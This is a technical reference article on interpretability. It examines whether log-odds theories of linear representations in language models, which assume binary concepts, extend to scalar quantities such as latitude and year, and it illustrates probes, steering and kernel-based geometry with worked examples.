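# Continuous quantities in language models and the binary-contrast assumption of log-odds theories

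## Binary concepts, scalar quantities and how they are measured

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The network represents the text as lists of numbers. Much of interpretability, the study of how such networks work internally, is based on the idea that a concept such as gender or sentiment corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

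Two well-known theories explain why such directions should arise, one by Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch, the other by Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*. Both start from concepts with two values, such as male and female. But simple linear methods also recover quantities from language models, such as the latitude of a city, the year a film came out and the size of a number. It isn't obvious that a theory built on pairs of opposites applies to these quantities.

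### From activations to log-odds

Current language models process text through a stack of layers, computing a vector called an activation for each token at each layer. In Meta's Llama-2 models (2023), which many of the experiments use, an activation has between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers. The model predicts the next token from the activation at the final layer and last position, called the context embedding. Jiang and colleagues write it as f(x), where x is the text so far. The model also stores an unembedding vector g(y), of the same length, for every token y it can output.

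To score a token, the model multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. This dot product is the token's logit. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′)), with the sum running over all tokens y′.

Take the text "The ruler of a kingdom is a" and shrink the vectors to two numbers each. Let f(x) = (2, 1), g(king) = (1.5, 1) and g(queen) = (0.5, 1). The logits are 4 for "king" and 2 for "queen", and their exponentials are about 54.6 and 7.4. If the sum over the whole vocabulary comes to 100, the model gives "king" 55% and "queen" 7%. If it comes to 1,000, the figures are 5.5% and 0.7%. Either way "king" is about 7.4 times as likely, because the sum cancels when one probability is divided by the other. The logarithm of that ratio, the log-odds, is just the difference of the logits:

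log [p(king | x) / p(queen | x)] = f(x) · (g(king) − g(queen)) = (2, 1) · (1, 0) = 2.

In this example, the direction is (1, 0). Moving f(x) one unit along it multiplies the odds of "king" against "queen" by e, about 2.7, while moving f(x) along (0, 1) does not change those odds.

### Two values or a whole scale

In Jiang and colleagues' model of language, every concept is a hidden variable equal to 0 or 1. "King" and "queen" form a counterfactual pair because they differ only in gender. The difference between their vectors then represents gender.

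Latitude has more than two values, and those values have an order and distances between them. Singapore, Cairo and Oslo lie at about 1, 30 and 60 degrees north, which we round to 0, 30 and 60. Cairo is between the other two cities and about equally far from each. A binary concept has only two values, with nothing between them and only one distance. Latitude also has no natural pair of words to contrast. We can compute the log-odds of "Oslo" against "Singapore", or of "Oslo" against "Cairo", but nothing about latitude makes either pair the right one. The poles are opposites in a sense, but no city is at either pole. The city names also differ in more than latitude, because replacing "Oslo" with "Singapore" changes the country, the language and the weather too.

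Some yes-or-no concepts are also hard to express as word pairs. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) gives the example of truthfulness, which no single pair of tokens expresses. The mismatch is more fundamental for scalar quantities (ordered values with distances between them). Modell (2026) states in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* that continuous concepts do not fit the binary framework.

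### Probes and steering

The usual way to look for a quantity in a model is a linear probe. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran thousands of names of places and works through Llama-2 models and saved the activation at the last token of each name. They then looked for the weights W that best turn the activations A into the known values Y, by minimising

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖².

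The first term is the squared error. The second penalises large weights, to keep a probe with thousands of adjustable numbers from memorising its examples. This method is called ridge regression, and the probe should be judged by its predictions for names left out of the fitting.

The standard score is R², which is one minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error from always guessing the average. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. Rank correlation, most commonly Spearman's, depends only on order. For example, Singapore, Cairo and Oslo lie at latitudes of about 0, 30 and 60 degrees. If a probe predicts 20, 30 and 40, the order is right and the rank correlation is 1. But the squared errors add up to about 800, against about 1,800 for guessing 30 every time, so R² is only 0.56.

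In steering, the experimenter changes an activation while the model runs, usually by adding a vector, and observes the output. Adding a "northward" vector at the word "Cairo" should make the model answer as if Cairo were further north.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that the probe's weights are a different kind of object from that vector, even though a computer stores both as the same sort of list. Suppose someone multiplies one coordinate of the activations by ten and adjusts the rest of the network so that its outputs stay the same. The step from Cairo to Oslo along that coordinate grows tenfold, so the probe weight that reads the coordinate has to shrink tenfold to return the same latitude. Converting the weights into the vector, or the reverse, requires choosing a way to measure lengths and angles, and the softmax doesn't determine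 that choice. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that multiplying all the unembedding vectors by an invertible matrix and all the context embeddings by its inverse transpose leaves every probability unchanged.

### What a good probe score leaves open

The claim that activations lie along a straight line as latitude rises is stronger than the claim that a linear probe can recover latitude. Suppose the activations for Singapore, Cairo and Oslo are (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). A probe that multiplies the first coordinate by 30 and adds 30 gives latitudes of 0, 30 and 60 degrees, which are close to the true values. But the path from Singapore to Cairo to Oslo makes a right-angle turn at Cairo.

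Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) show in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a linear probe can recover a quantity almost perfectly from a network that has learned nothing. They passed points from a flat square through a fixed scrambling function and then through a small neural network with random weights, and the probe succeeded once the network was about 100 units wide. They propose also running the regression in reverse, predicting the activation from the quantity. The random network had a reverse R² of about 0.2. Networks trained to report the points scored 0.99 with a penalty on large weights and 0.78 without it, although both had a forward R² of 1.000.

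In DINOv3, an image model, Kutluozen and colleagues found a forward R² of 0.88 and a reverse R² of 0.18 for the positions of objects in drawn scenes. They did not test language models. A low reverse score is hard to interpret on its own, because it can mean that the path bends or that the activation carries a lot besides the quantity, as an activation for "Cairo" surely does. Averaging the activations of many cities at the same latitude before fitting would remove some of that extra content. A high reverse score is easier to interpret. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) explains that it implies the activations lie mostly in a flat subspace with few dimensions, which a high forward score does not.

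The remaining claim is that the model uses the quantity to produce its answers. Gurnee and Tegmark warn that decoding a quantity does not establish this, and an experiment by Modell illustrates why. In Llama 2-7b, which has 32 layers, probes for the release years of songs, films and books improve through the first half of the layers and then level off. Steering the year at the end of the title works best around layer 8 or 14, depending on the decade of the work. From layer 20 on, probes can still decode the year, but steering it has no effect on the answer, presumably because the model has already passed the year to later tokens.

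Another test is to damage the representation. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, added random noise to the few dimensions in which they had located dates and times in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Accuracy on questions about dates and times fell, even when they disturbed only two dimensions. The same noise in randomly chosen subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions made no detectable difference. This is decent evidence that the model needs those dimensions, but weaker evidence about the representation's shape, since noise would disrupt a straight line and a curve alike. Steering the representation to a chosen value is a more demanding test, because the experimenter has to predict which wrong answer the model will give.

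### Five ways to encode a latitude

If latitude can be decoded from a model's activations, the simplest possible arrangement is a straight line on which equal differences in latitude correspond to equal distances. The step from Singapore to Cairo would then be roughly the same as the step from Cairo to Oslo, since each covers about 30 degrees of latitude.

In a compressed code, the cities' representations still lie in order along a straight line but crowd together towards one end, as on a logarithmic scale. For example, the step from Cairo to Oslo might be half as long as the step from Singapore to Cairo. R² falls only slightly. With those spacings, the best linear probe still scores 0.96, though it places Cairo about 6 degrees too far north.

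In a curved code, the cities keep their order but lie along a curve that arches through several dimensions. Modell describes the general case, in which a concept with the shape of an interval becomes a curve that may twist through more dimensions than the concept seems to need. The curvature can be detected by comparing straight-line distances. If Singapore, Cairo and Oslo lie on a straight line in that order, the distance from Singapore to Oslo equals the sum of the two shorter distances. If they lie on a half circle of radius 1, with Cairo at the top, the two shorter distances are 1.41 each and the longest is 2, which is less than their sum. Rank correlation can't detect the curvature because it measures only order. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025), years follow a curve that weaves through the space, and their order along it matches the calendar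 with a Spearman correlation of over 0.99.

A piecewise code for latitude has no single latitude direction in the activation, but separate directions for regions such as the tropics, the Mediterranean and the far north. Gurnee and Tegmark raise this possibility against their own results: if a model only recorded which country a place is in, a probe could still produce a good latitude by adding up the country directions, each weighted by that country's latitude. The latitudes would then come from the probe rather than the model. However, piecewise readouts can also work on a smooth curve. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) covers such a curve with many small linear probes, each of which transfers only to nearby values.

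Finally, a code may cover only part of a quantity's range. A code for latitude might be linear from Singapore through Cairo to perhaps 45 degrees and then level off, so that Milan and Oslo have nearly the same value in the code. Steering would show the same limit, with one push north changing the model's answer and a second having no further effect.

These shapes can be hard to tell apart. A short stretch of a curve looks straight, and an apparent end of a line may be where a curve bends away from the probe. To compare shapes, Tiblias and colleagues write each candidate as a rule for the distance between two values, such as the plain difference for a line or the difference of logarithms for a compressed one. They then look for the linear projection whose distances best match the rule. The scores of rival shapes were often so close that identifying the best fit required repeated resampling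 and significance tests.

### Stating a claim that can fail

"Latitude is linearly represented" could mean many different things. Lee and colleagues propose that such a claim should name the model, the location inside it, the feature and the data. The feature's definition includes how error is measured and how much is tolerated. Under their proposal, the representation has formed if some linear readout has an average error within that tolerance over those data. That the model uses the representation is a separate claim, which requires that a specified intervention on the representation produce the corresponding change in the output.

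A complete claim about latitude might specify layer 50 of Llama-2-70b, the last token of a city's name, a given list of cities, latitude in degrees, and a mean squared error of at most 25, which allows a typical error of 5 degrees. The compressed code above would pass, with a mean squared error of about 21, but it would fail if the typical error allowed were 2 degrees. The right-angled path passes at any tolerance, so meeting this first condition shows that a quantity is decodable but doesn't show whether its path is straight.

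Lee and colleagues have good reasons to ask for each item. Results depend on the data. Word vectors from GloVe, an older system, solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one. The definition of the feature can matter even more. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear probes told black pieces from white ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but reached 99% when they classified pieces by whether they belonged to the player about to move.

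The location of linear structure in the network is the biggest problem for the log-odds theories. Their theorems cover only the final layer, because that is the only layer where the activation is multiplied by the unembedding vectors. However, the performance of probes for place and time levels off about halfway through the network, and Lee and colleagues list as an open problem why linear structure is clearer in the middle layers than in the final layer.

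## The log-odds theories and where they assume two values

The two log-odds theories address different questions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2024) starts from word pairs whose differences point the same way and works out what follows for probes and steering. Jiang and colleagues try to explain why training would make those differences point the same way. Both rely on the softmax identity from the "king" and "queen" example, under which log-odds are a dot product with f(x).

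### Word pairs, probes and steering

Researchers had used "linear representation" in at least three senses: that the differences between paired words share a direction, that a linear probe can measure a concept, or that adding a vector changes a concept without changing others. Park and colleagues show how these senses are related.

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" treats a concept as a hidden variable W that depends on the context and influences the next word. To keep the exposition simple, the paper restricts W to the values 0 and 1. Gender is then a collection of counterfactual pairs, such as "woman" and "man" or "queen" and "king". The paper also assumes that the value of W can be read from the word alone, so "king" always counts as male.

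A vector v represents W in the unembedding space if, for every pair, the difference g(y1) − g(y0) is a positive multiple of v. In the earlier example, g(king) − g(queen) = (1, 0). If g(man) = (1, −1) and g(woman) = (−1, −1), then g(man) − g(woman) = (2, 0). Both differences are positive multiples of v = (1, 0), so v represents gender.

The central theorem states that, for every pair,

log [p(y1 | x) / p(y0 | x)] = α f(x) · v,

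where the positive number α depends on the pair but v does not. The proof is short. By the softmax identity, the left side equals f(x) · (g(y1) − g(y0)), and by definition that difference is αv. With f(x) = (2, 1), the log-odds are 2 for "king" against "queen" (α = 1) and 4 for "man" against "woman" (α = 2).

So v works as a linear probe for gender without being fitted to labelled contexts. It can also isolate a concept better than a fitted probe. If the French texts in a dataset are mostly about men, a probe fitted to detect language may also respond to gender, whereas a direction taken from translation pairs should not.

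To steer the model, the experimenter adds a different vector, u, to f(x). Park and colleagues define u using pairs of contexts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,", which differ in the odds of gender but not in those of other concepts. They prove that u · v is positive, and that u · v′ is zero for the direction v′ of any concept that is causally separable from gender, meaning that the two can vary freely together. Language and gender are causally separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word can't change from English to both French and Russian at once.

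The steering theorem follows from the same identity. Adding cu to f(x) changes the log-odds of a gender pair by cα(u · v) but does not change those of a language pair. In Llama-2 7B, Park and colleagues added a vector pointing towards "female" to the embedding of "Long live the". As they increased its strength, "queen" rose from the fourth most likely next token to the first, and "king" dropped out of the top five.

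To convert v into u, Park and colleagues measure angles with a causal inner product, under which causally separable concepts are perpendicular. They prove that the conversion works if there are enough causally separable concepts to fill the space, and estimate the inner product as

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(g)⁻¹ b,

where Cov(g) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors across the vocabulary. The formula rests on an assumption of independence. If you draw a word at random from the vocabulary, learning that it is French should tell you nothing about whether it is male or female. Even then the theory leaves one free number per dimension, 4,096 of them in Llama-2 7B. Park and colleagues set them all to 1, since they have no principle for choosing.

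They tested 27 concepts. For all of them except the relation between a thing and its part, the differences between paired words aligned with a shared direction much better than the differences between random words did. Two of the concepts are scales: size, from small to big, and how common a word is, with pairs such as "bad" and "terrible". The results show that words from two ends of a scale differ in a consistent direction, but not where a word from the middle would fall, because each pair contains only words from the two ends.

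### Why training might make the differences parallel

In Jiang and colleagues' model, a concept vector lists the value of every concept, such as (1, 0, 1), and each concept vector has its own token. With only two concepts, royalty and gender, the four tokens could be "king", "queen", "man" and "woman". A context fixes the values of some concepts and leaves the rest open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender, so the next token is "king" or "queen". Their probabilities depend only on the concepts the context fixes. Training gives every context a vector f and every token a vector g so that the softmax reproduces these probabilities.

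Theorem 3 derives parallel differences from matched log-odds. Suppose that 60% of the people in the training text are men and that gender is independent of royalty. In contexts that leave gender open, the odds of "king" against "queen" should then be 60 to 40, and so should the odds of "man" against "woman". The theorem assumes that the model has learned exactly such odds. For every context that leaves concept Cᵢ open, and every two tokens y0 and y1 that differ only in having Cᵢ = 0 or Cᵢ = 1,

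log [p(y0 | x) / p(y1 | x)] = log [p(Cᵢ = 0) / p(Cᵢ = 1)].

By the theorem, the differences g(y1) − g(y0) are parallel when projected onto the space those contexts span.

This follows from the softmax identity, which makes f(x) · (g(king) − g(queen)) equal to log(60/40), or about 0.41, for every context x that leaves gender open. The same holds for g(man) − g(woman). Two vectors that have the same dot product with every member of a set have the same component in the space the set spans, so the two differences share that component, which makes them parallel.

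By this argument, if the two values of a concept are equally common, the log-odds are zero, and so are the components. The theorem then holds only trivially, because zero vectors are parallel, and whatever separates "king" from "queen" must lie outside the space that the theorem covers. Independence also doesn't quite guarantee the premise. After "The ruler of a kingdom is a", the true probabilities of "man" and "woman" are both zero in this model, so their ratio is undefined, but the theorem requires the learned ratio to be 60 to 40.

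When a concept depends on others, Jiang and colleagues can prove only that its differences lie in a subspace with at most 2ⁿ dimensions, where n is the number of concepts directly linked to it. If gender were directly linked to five other concepts, its differences could span up to 32 dimensions.

They acknowledge that matched log-odds may be a restrictive assumption, but their simulations suggest it isn't necessary. They trained small models on three to seven concepts with randomly generated dependencies. The differences for a given concept had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97, where 1 means exactly parallel.

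Theorem 4 offers another explanation, based on gradient descent, the training method that repeatedly adjusts a model's numbers in the direction that most reduces its error. Take a context that settles only that the next word is male, with embedding f₁, and one that settles only that it is female, with embedding f₀. "Queen" should have probability zero after the male context, and "king" should have probability zero after the female one. If Δ stands for g(king) − g(queen), training has to make f₁ · Δ very large and f₀ · Δ very negative. The theorem assumes that training minimises

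exp(−f₁ · Δ) + exp(f₀ · Δ),

summed over all word pairs, while f₁ and f₀ stay fixed.

This is a two-class classification problem in which Δ acts as the weights of a classifier that tells the two contexts apart. The sum splits into a separate problem for each word pair. No finite Δ brings the loss to zero, so Δ keeps growing, but Soudry and colleagues showed in 2018 that under such a loss its direction converges to the one that separates the classes by the widest margin. If f₁ = (3, 1) and f₀ = (1, 3), that direction is (1, −1). The difference g(man) − g(woman) has to separate the same two contexts, so it also turns towards (1, −1), whatever its initial direction.

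If training also adjusts the context embeddings, and all the vectors start out perpendicular and equally long, then f₁ − f₀ also becomes parallel to Δ. In Llama-2 7B, Jiang and colleagues compared the embeddings of French texts with those of their Spanish translations. The average difference aligned better with related word-pair directions than with unrelated ones, though less closely than in the simulations. This is roughly what one would expect if Theorem 4 describes one of many influences on the embeddings, since real contexts rarely determine exactly one concept.

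### The premises one by one

The table lists the premises of both theories. "Independence" means statistical independence between concepts, and "every combination" means that the values of different concepts must occur together in all possible ways.

| Where it enters | Premise | Two values? | Independence? | Every combination? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both theories | The output is a softmax | No | No | No |
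| Word-pair theorem | Words form pairs that differ in one concept | Yes | No | Each word needs a partner |
| Steering theorem | Other concepts can vary freely | No | No | Yes, for each two concepts |
| Formula for the causal inner product | Concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary | No | Yes | No |
| Hidden-concept model | A context settles a concept or leaves it open | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hidden-concept model | Each concept vector has its own token | No | No | Yes |
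| Theorem 3 | Log-odds match in all open contexts | Only as stated | Yes, to justify it | Yes |
| Theorem 4 | Training separates two contexts | Yes | No | Each word needs a partner |

The word-pair theorem needs two values because two values have only one difference between them. Latitudes of 0, 30 and 60 degrees give three differences, and the definition doesn't specify whether the step from 0 to 30 should be parallel to the step from 30 to 60. Some features don't have two values to contrast. Lee and colleagues point to a well-known feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which has no opposite.

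The hidden-concept model assumes two values less obviously, in how it describes contexts. If gender has two values, a context either settles it or leaves both possible. But a context can narrow down a latitude without settling it. "A city in Scandinavia" rules out the latitudes of Singapore and Cairo but leaves those of Oslo and Copenhagen possible. The model's notation can't represent this partial knowledge, because it can only mark a concept in a context as 0, 1 or "unknown".

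The proof of Theorem 3 does not depend on there being only two values, so it would work for any two latitudes out of many. But it would give each pair of latitudes its own direction, and proving that these directions are parallel requires a further premise about how the odds change along the scale. Theorem 4 generalises less well, because the difference between "Cairo" and "Singapore" has to separate one pair of contexts, while the difference between "Oslo" and "Cairo" has to separate another. The widest-margin directions for these problems agree only if the context embeddings happen to be in the right places.

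The independence assumption fits latitude poorly, because latitude is closely tied to climate, language and country. If latitude consists of n binary variables, the weaker result for dependent concepts still applies, but it allows a subspace of up to 2ⁿ dimensions, which could easily contain a curved representation of latitude.

The requirement that every combination occur is unrealistic even for binary concepts. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, enough for every combination of only 14 concepts, because 15 would need 32,768 tokens. Jiang and colleagues accept that real text can't supply every combination, and report that linear structure still appeared in simulations with incomplete sets. But in their own illustration, where a model of three concepts learned only from contexts involving two of them, the direction for one concept depended on the value of the other. In such a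 model, the gender direction could differ between royal words and ordinary ones. The requirement is even less realistic for latitude, since no token names a city that is just like Oslo but on the equator.

### Categories, contrasting prompts and posteriors

Several later papers relax some of these premises. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) replaces opposites with attributes that a word either has or lacks, such as being an animal. The vector for "animal" should raise the probability of animal words without changing the odds between them. Every animal word must therefore have the same dot product with the vector. If "dog" had a larger one than "cat", adding the vector would make "dog" more likely relative to "cat". With a suitable choice of origin, all other words have a dot product of zero.

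A category with several values, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, then becomes a polytope, a flat-sided shape with one corner for each value. Park and colleagues estimated vectors for 593 groups of nouns and 364 groups of verbs in Google's Gemma-2B, using 70% of the words in each group and holding out the rest. For the nouns, the held-out words had scaled projections near 1, as predicted, while random words had projections near 0. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the held-out words' projections fell to about 0.

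This is good evidence that the model separates such groups of words along a direction. The evidence for the shapes is weaker. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of Park and colleagues' two papers, argues that the perpendicular directions and polytopes appear practically everywhere, including where they shouldn't. This is plausible because, in thousands of dimensions, unrelated vectors are usually close to perpendicular, and almost any four points form the corners of a tetrahedron.

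The polytope discards differences in degree, which matter most for a scalar quantity. An attribute such as "northern" would apply equally to Oslo and to Tromsø, which is about 10 degrees further north. Treating each latitude as a separate category would still lose the order of the latitudes. Park and colleagues prove that the polytope for what they call natural categories is a simplex, in which no corner lies between two others, so Cairo would no longer be between Singapore and Oslo. The 181 whole-degree latitudes from pole to pole would span 180 dimensions. A linear probe could still recover latitude perfectly by assigning the right number to each corner, but the order would come from the probe.

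*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* keeps the opposites but expresses them in whole prompts, for example one about love and one about hate. For each pair, the method subtracts the activations for one prompt from those for the other and scales the difference to a standard length. It then adds up the scaled differences. The sum gives the most likely direction if they scatter around the true one according to a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is roughly a bell curve for directions. The method works at any layer and avoids the ambiguity of single words. "King" and "queen", for example, differ in gender, but also in their first letter and in their rank as playing cards, where they are one step apart on an ordered scale.

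The paper's introduction describes the framework as free of restrictive definitions such as binary concepts, but its central definition is still of a binary concept, which it represents as a unit vector. The method therefore assumes a straight direction. Someone could apply it to prompts about northern and southern cities and get a usable steering vector, but the averaging would hide any difference between the step from Singapore to Cairo and the step from Cairo to Oslo.

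*I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to covering scalar quantities. It allows any pattern of dependence between concepts and drops the one-to-one map to tokens. Each hidden concept takes one of a finite number of values, and that number can be more than two and can differ between concepts. The theory therefore permits a calendar year, a month or a latitude rounded to whole degrees, but not latitude as a real number. The values are only labels, and the theorem does not use their order or the distances between them. Earlier work by Rajendran and colleagues has continuous concepts, but Liu and colleagues object that it treats the text as continuous too.

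Their main result is that, approximately,

f(x) = A [log p(c₁ | x), …, log p(c_ℓ | x)] + b,

where c₁ to c_ℓ are all the possible combinations of concept values, A is a matrix and b is a constant vector. The probabilities p(c | x) are posteriors, meaning how likely each combination is given the text so far. Suppose latitude is the only concept and a text gives 0, 30 and 60 degrees probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The logarithms are −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30, and apart from b the context embedding is the sum of the three columns of A, weighted by those numbers.

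The derivation again goes through log-odds. For any token y and combination c, Bayes' rule gives

log p(y | x) = log p(c | x) + log p(y | c) − log p(c | x, y).

Liu and colleagues average this over the combinations that y makes likely and subtract the same expression for a reference token. The left side is then a log-odds, equal to f(x) times a difference of unembedding vectors, and the right side is linear in the log posteriors apart from a remainder. Repeating this with enough different tokens lets them solve for f(x). The remainder disappears if the text and the next token together determine the concepts exactly. If they do so only approximately, the proof needs further conditions, one of which is that the chosen tokens carry almost the same information about the concepts, which would exclude using both "Oslo" and "Singapore".

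If two texts differ in a single concept, their embeddings differ by a weighted sum of vectors, one for each value of that concept. Liu and colleagues show that the sum reduces to a single direction when the concept is binary, but it doesn't reduce this way for 181 latitudes. Any order among the latitudes would have to come from the matrix A, whose columns depend on how strongly each token indicates each value. Neighbouring latitudes would have similar columns if the same tokens indicated both, and a theory of word co-occurrence might show that they do. The experiments don't test concepts with more than two values either. The simulations used binary concepts, and the tests on real models used the same 27 binary concepts as Park and colleagues.

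### The final layer and the next token

Even if the theorems were extended to scalar quantities, they would still apply only to the final layer. Halfway through Llama-2 7B, the activation still has to pass through 16 nonlinear layers, so a vector added there has no fixed effect on the log-odds of any two tokens. It might favour "Oslo" over "Cairo" in one sentence and have no effect in another. Park and colleagues state that they don't address the activations of intermediate layers. Jiang and colleagues' model has no layers, because training assigns a vector directly to each context. Their result therefore doesn't depend on the model's architecture, but it also can't distinguish layer 16 from layer 32.

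The theories also concern only concepts that affect the next token. Park and colleagues define a concept as something that could, in principle, be manipulated to affect the output. In the sentence "She landed in Cairo and went straight to the hotel", Gurnee and Tegmark's probes would read latitude at "Cairo", where the model is predicting "and" or perhaps a comma. The odds between those two hardly depend on latitude, so log-odds at that position give little reason for the model to represent it there. More likely, the model represents latitude because it may be needed to predict later tokens, for instance if the next sentence is about the weather, but the theorems don't describe how information moves from one position to another.

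Defenders of the theories can reasonably reply that the geometry of the final layer should shape the layers before it, because the error in next-token training originates at the softmax and everything the model learns comes through it. These models are also transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running total, so a direction from the middle of the network may survive to the end. Park and colleagues write in their paper on categories that they are optimistic that understanding the softmax will help to explain the internal structure. No theorem supports this hope yet, and it does not explain why the middle layers have clearer linear structure.

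The defenders' position is stronger on the number of values. Park and colleagues adopted two values for convenience, and the softmax identity holds for any two tokens, regardless of what they mean. Binary concepts can also form a scale. If one concept is "north of 15 degrees" and another is "north of 45 degrees", then Singapore is (0, 0), Cairo is (1, 0) and Oslo is (1, 1).

This construction breaks both the premise that every combination occurs and the assumption of independence, because no city is north of 45 degrees without also being north of 15. Jiang and colleagues drew the conditional probabilities in their simulations from between 0.3 and 0.7, and here one of them is zero, so their results don't show how much this matters. In those simulations, the directions for different concepts were nearly perpendicular, even when the concepts depended on each other. If the two thresholds behaved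 the same way, the path from Singapore to Oslo would turn at a right angle at Cairo. A linear probe could still read latitude from that path, so the theory would explain why the probes succeed without predicting a straight line.

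## What softmax log-odds imply for a scalar quantity

The log-odds theories lack a premise about how the odds between two values change along a scale. If we add one, the softmax identity largely determines the shape of the final-layer representation. The calculations below are original to this reference.

### A bell curve over years

Suppose a model has one token for every year and has to complete "This photograph dates from". The earlier text points to some year z, and the model gives each year v a probability proportional to

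exp(−(v − z)² / 2σ²).

This is a bell curve centred on z, with a width set by σ. A function that describes how probability falls with the distance between two values is called a kernel. If σ is 10 and z is 1910, the model assigns a probability of about 4% to 1910 and about 2.4% each to 1900 and 1920.

Multiplying out the square gives three terms: vz/σ², −v²/2σ² and −z²/2σ². The last is the same for every token, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

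log [p(v1 | z) / p(v2 | z)] = z(v1 − v2)/σ² − (v1² − v2²)/2σ².

For 1910 against 1900 with σ = 10, this simplifies to 0.1 × (z − 1905). The log-odds are 0 at 1905, halfway between the two years. They are 0.5 at 1910 and 4.5 at 1950.

Two numbers per vector are enough to produce these log-odds. Counting years from 1900, let

f = (z/100, 1) and g(v) = (v, −v²/200).

Only the first number in f depends on z, so the contexts lie on a straight line, with equal steps for equal numbers of years. The tokens lie on a parabola, with 1900 at (0, 0), 1910 at (10, −0.5) and 1920 at (20, −2).

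A trained model could use other vectors, but for any two years, the dot product of f with the difference between their unembedding vectors would still have to rise by the same amount each time z rises by one. The part of f in the space spanned by those differences would therefore still move in equal steps along a straight line.

However, the year tokens don't meet the word-pair theorem's definition of a linear representation, even though the contexts form a perfect straight-line code. In the theorem, the log-odds of every word pair for a binary concept are a multiple of the same dot product, so a context that makes "king" and "queen" equally likely does the same for "man" and "woman". With years, 1910 and 1900 are equally likely at 1905, but 1920 and 1910 are equally likely at 1915. The differences between their vectors are (10, −0.5) and (10, −1.5). The first components match because the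 log-odds of both pairs change equally fast with z, but the second components differ because the pairs become equally likely at different values of z. The two differences therefore aren't parallel, as the definition requires them to be.

Statisticians call this structure an exponential family and credit the concept to Pitman, Darmois and Koopman in the 1930s. In an exponential family, the logarithm of a probability is the dot product of a parameter vector and a vector describing the outcome, minus a term that makes the probabilities add up to one. It can also include a term that depends only on the outcome. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) writes the softmax in this form, and *FishBack* (2026), a paper on steering, calls it an exponential family. The context embedding is the parameter vector. For any kernel, we can therefore find coordinates of the context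 by writing the kernel's logarithm as a sum of products, each with one factor that depends on z and one that depends on v. The factors that depend on z are the coordinates.

The theorem of Liu and colleagues says that f is a matrix A times the log posteriors plus a constant, and it leads to the same line. If the posterior over years is a bell curve with center z and fixed width σ, the log posterior of each year c is cz/σ² − c²/2σ² plus a term that is the same for all years. That shared term drops out because Liu and colleagues build A from differences between probability distributions, and the entries of each difference sum to zero. The remaining terms are linear in z. In this case the order of the years comes from the shape of the posterior, and A only has to preserve it.

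### How far the line extends

The line describes only contexts whose uncertainty has the shape of the kernel. If a text leaves the photograph's date as either 1900 or 1950, with equal probability, the correct distribution has two peaks. On the line, the logit of 1925 is always 3.1 above the average of the logits of 1900 and 1950. In the two-peaked distribution it must be 2.4 below that average, so this context must lie off the line.

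Park and colleagues study a similar contrast between two ways of moving from one context to another. The first follows the straight line between the context embeddings. Halfway from a context that predicts "Paris" to one that predicts "Berlin", this suppresses both cities and favours words that suit both contexts, such as "the". The second averages the two output distributions, which keeps probability on both cities. They show that this amounts to following a straight line between the contexts' average unembedding vectors, with each token's vector weighted by its probability.

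When the quantity is a year, the midpoint of the first path between 1900 and 1950 is a bell curve around 1925, and the midpoint of the second is the two-humped distribution. Park and colleagues note that a path that is straight in one space is generally bent in the other. In the bell curve example, the context embeddings form a line, but the average unembedding vector is about (z, −(z² + 100)/200), which traces a parabola.

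Training also tests the line only locally. If z is 2000, the formula requires log-odds of 9.5 for 1910 against 1900, which makes 1910 about 13,000 times as likely. But the probability of 1910 is then about 10⁻¹⁹, so neither year would appear in such a context in any realistic amount of text. A model could therefore fit its training text almost perfectly and still get these odds badly wrong. We should expect a straight line over a few multiples of σ, but we have less reason to expect one over a century.

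Outputs can level off even when the code is a perfect line. Suppose the vocabulary of years ends at 1950. If we steer f along the line so that z moves from 1950 to 1960 to 1970, the average predicted year moves only from about 1942 to 1945 to 1947. The embedding can move any distance, but as Park and colleagues point out, the average unembedding vector can't leave the region enclosed by the tokens' vectors. So outputs that level off don't show that the code has a bounded range.

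### Other kernels give other shapes

**A periodic kernel.** Months repeat, so December should be as close to January as June is to July. Let v and z be angles, with 30 degrees to a month, and let the probability be proportional to exp(κ cos(v − z)), where κ controls how sharp the peak is. Since

cos(v − z) = cos v cos z + sin v sin z,

we can set f = κ(cos z, sin z) and g(v) = (cos v, sin v). Both contexts and tokens now lie on circles. With κ = 2, the log-odds of January against July are 4 in a January context, 3.5 in February, 2 in March, 0 in April and −4 in July.

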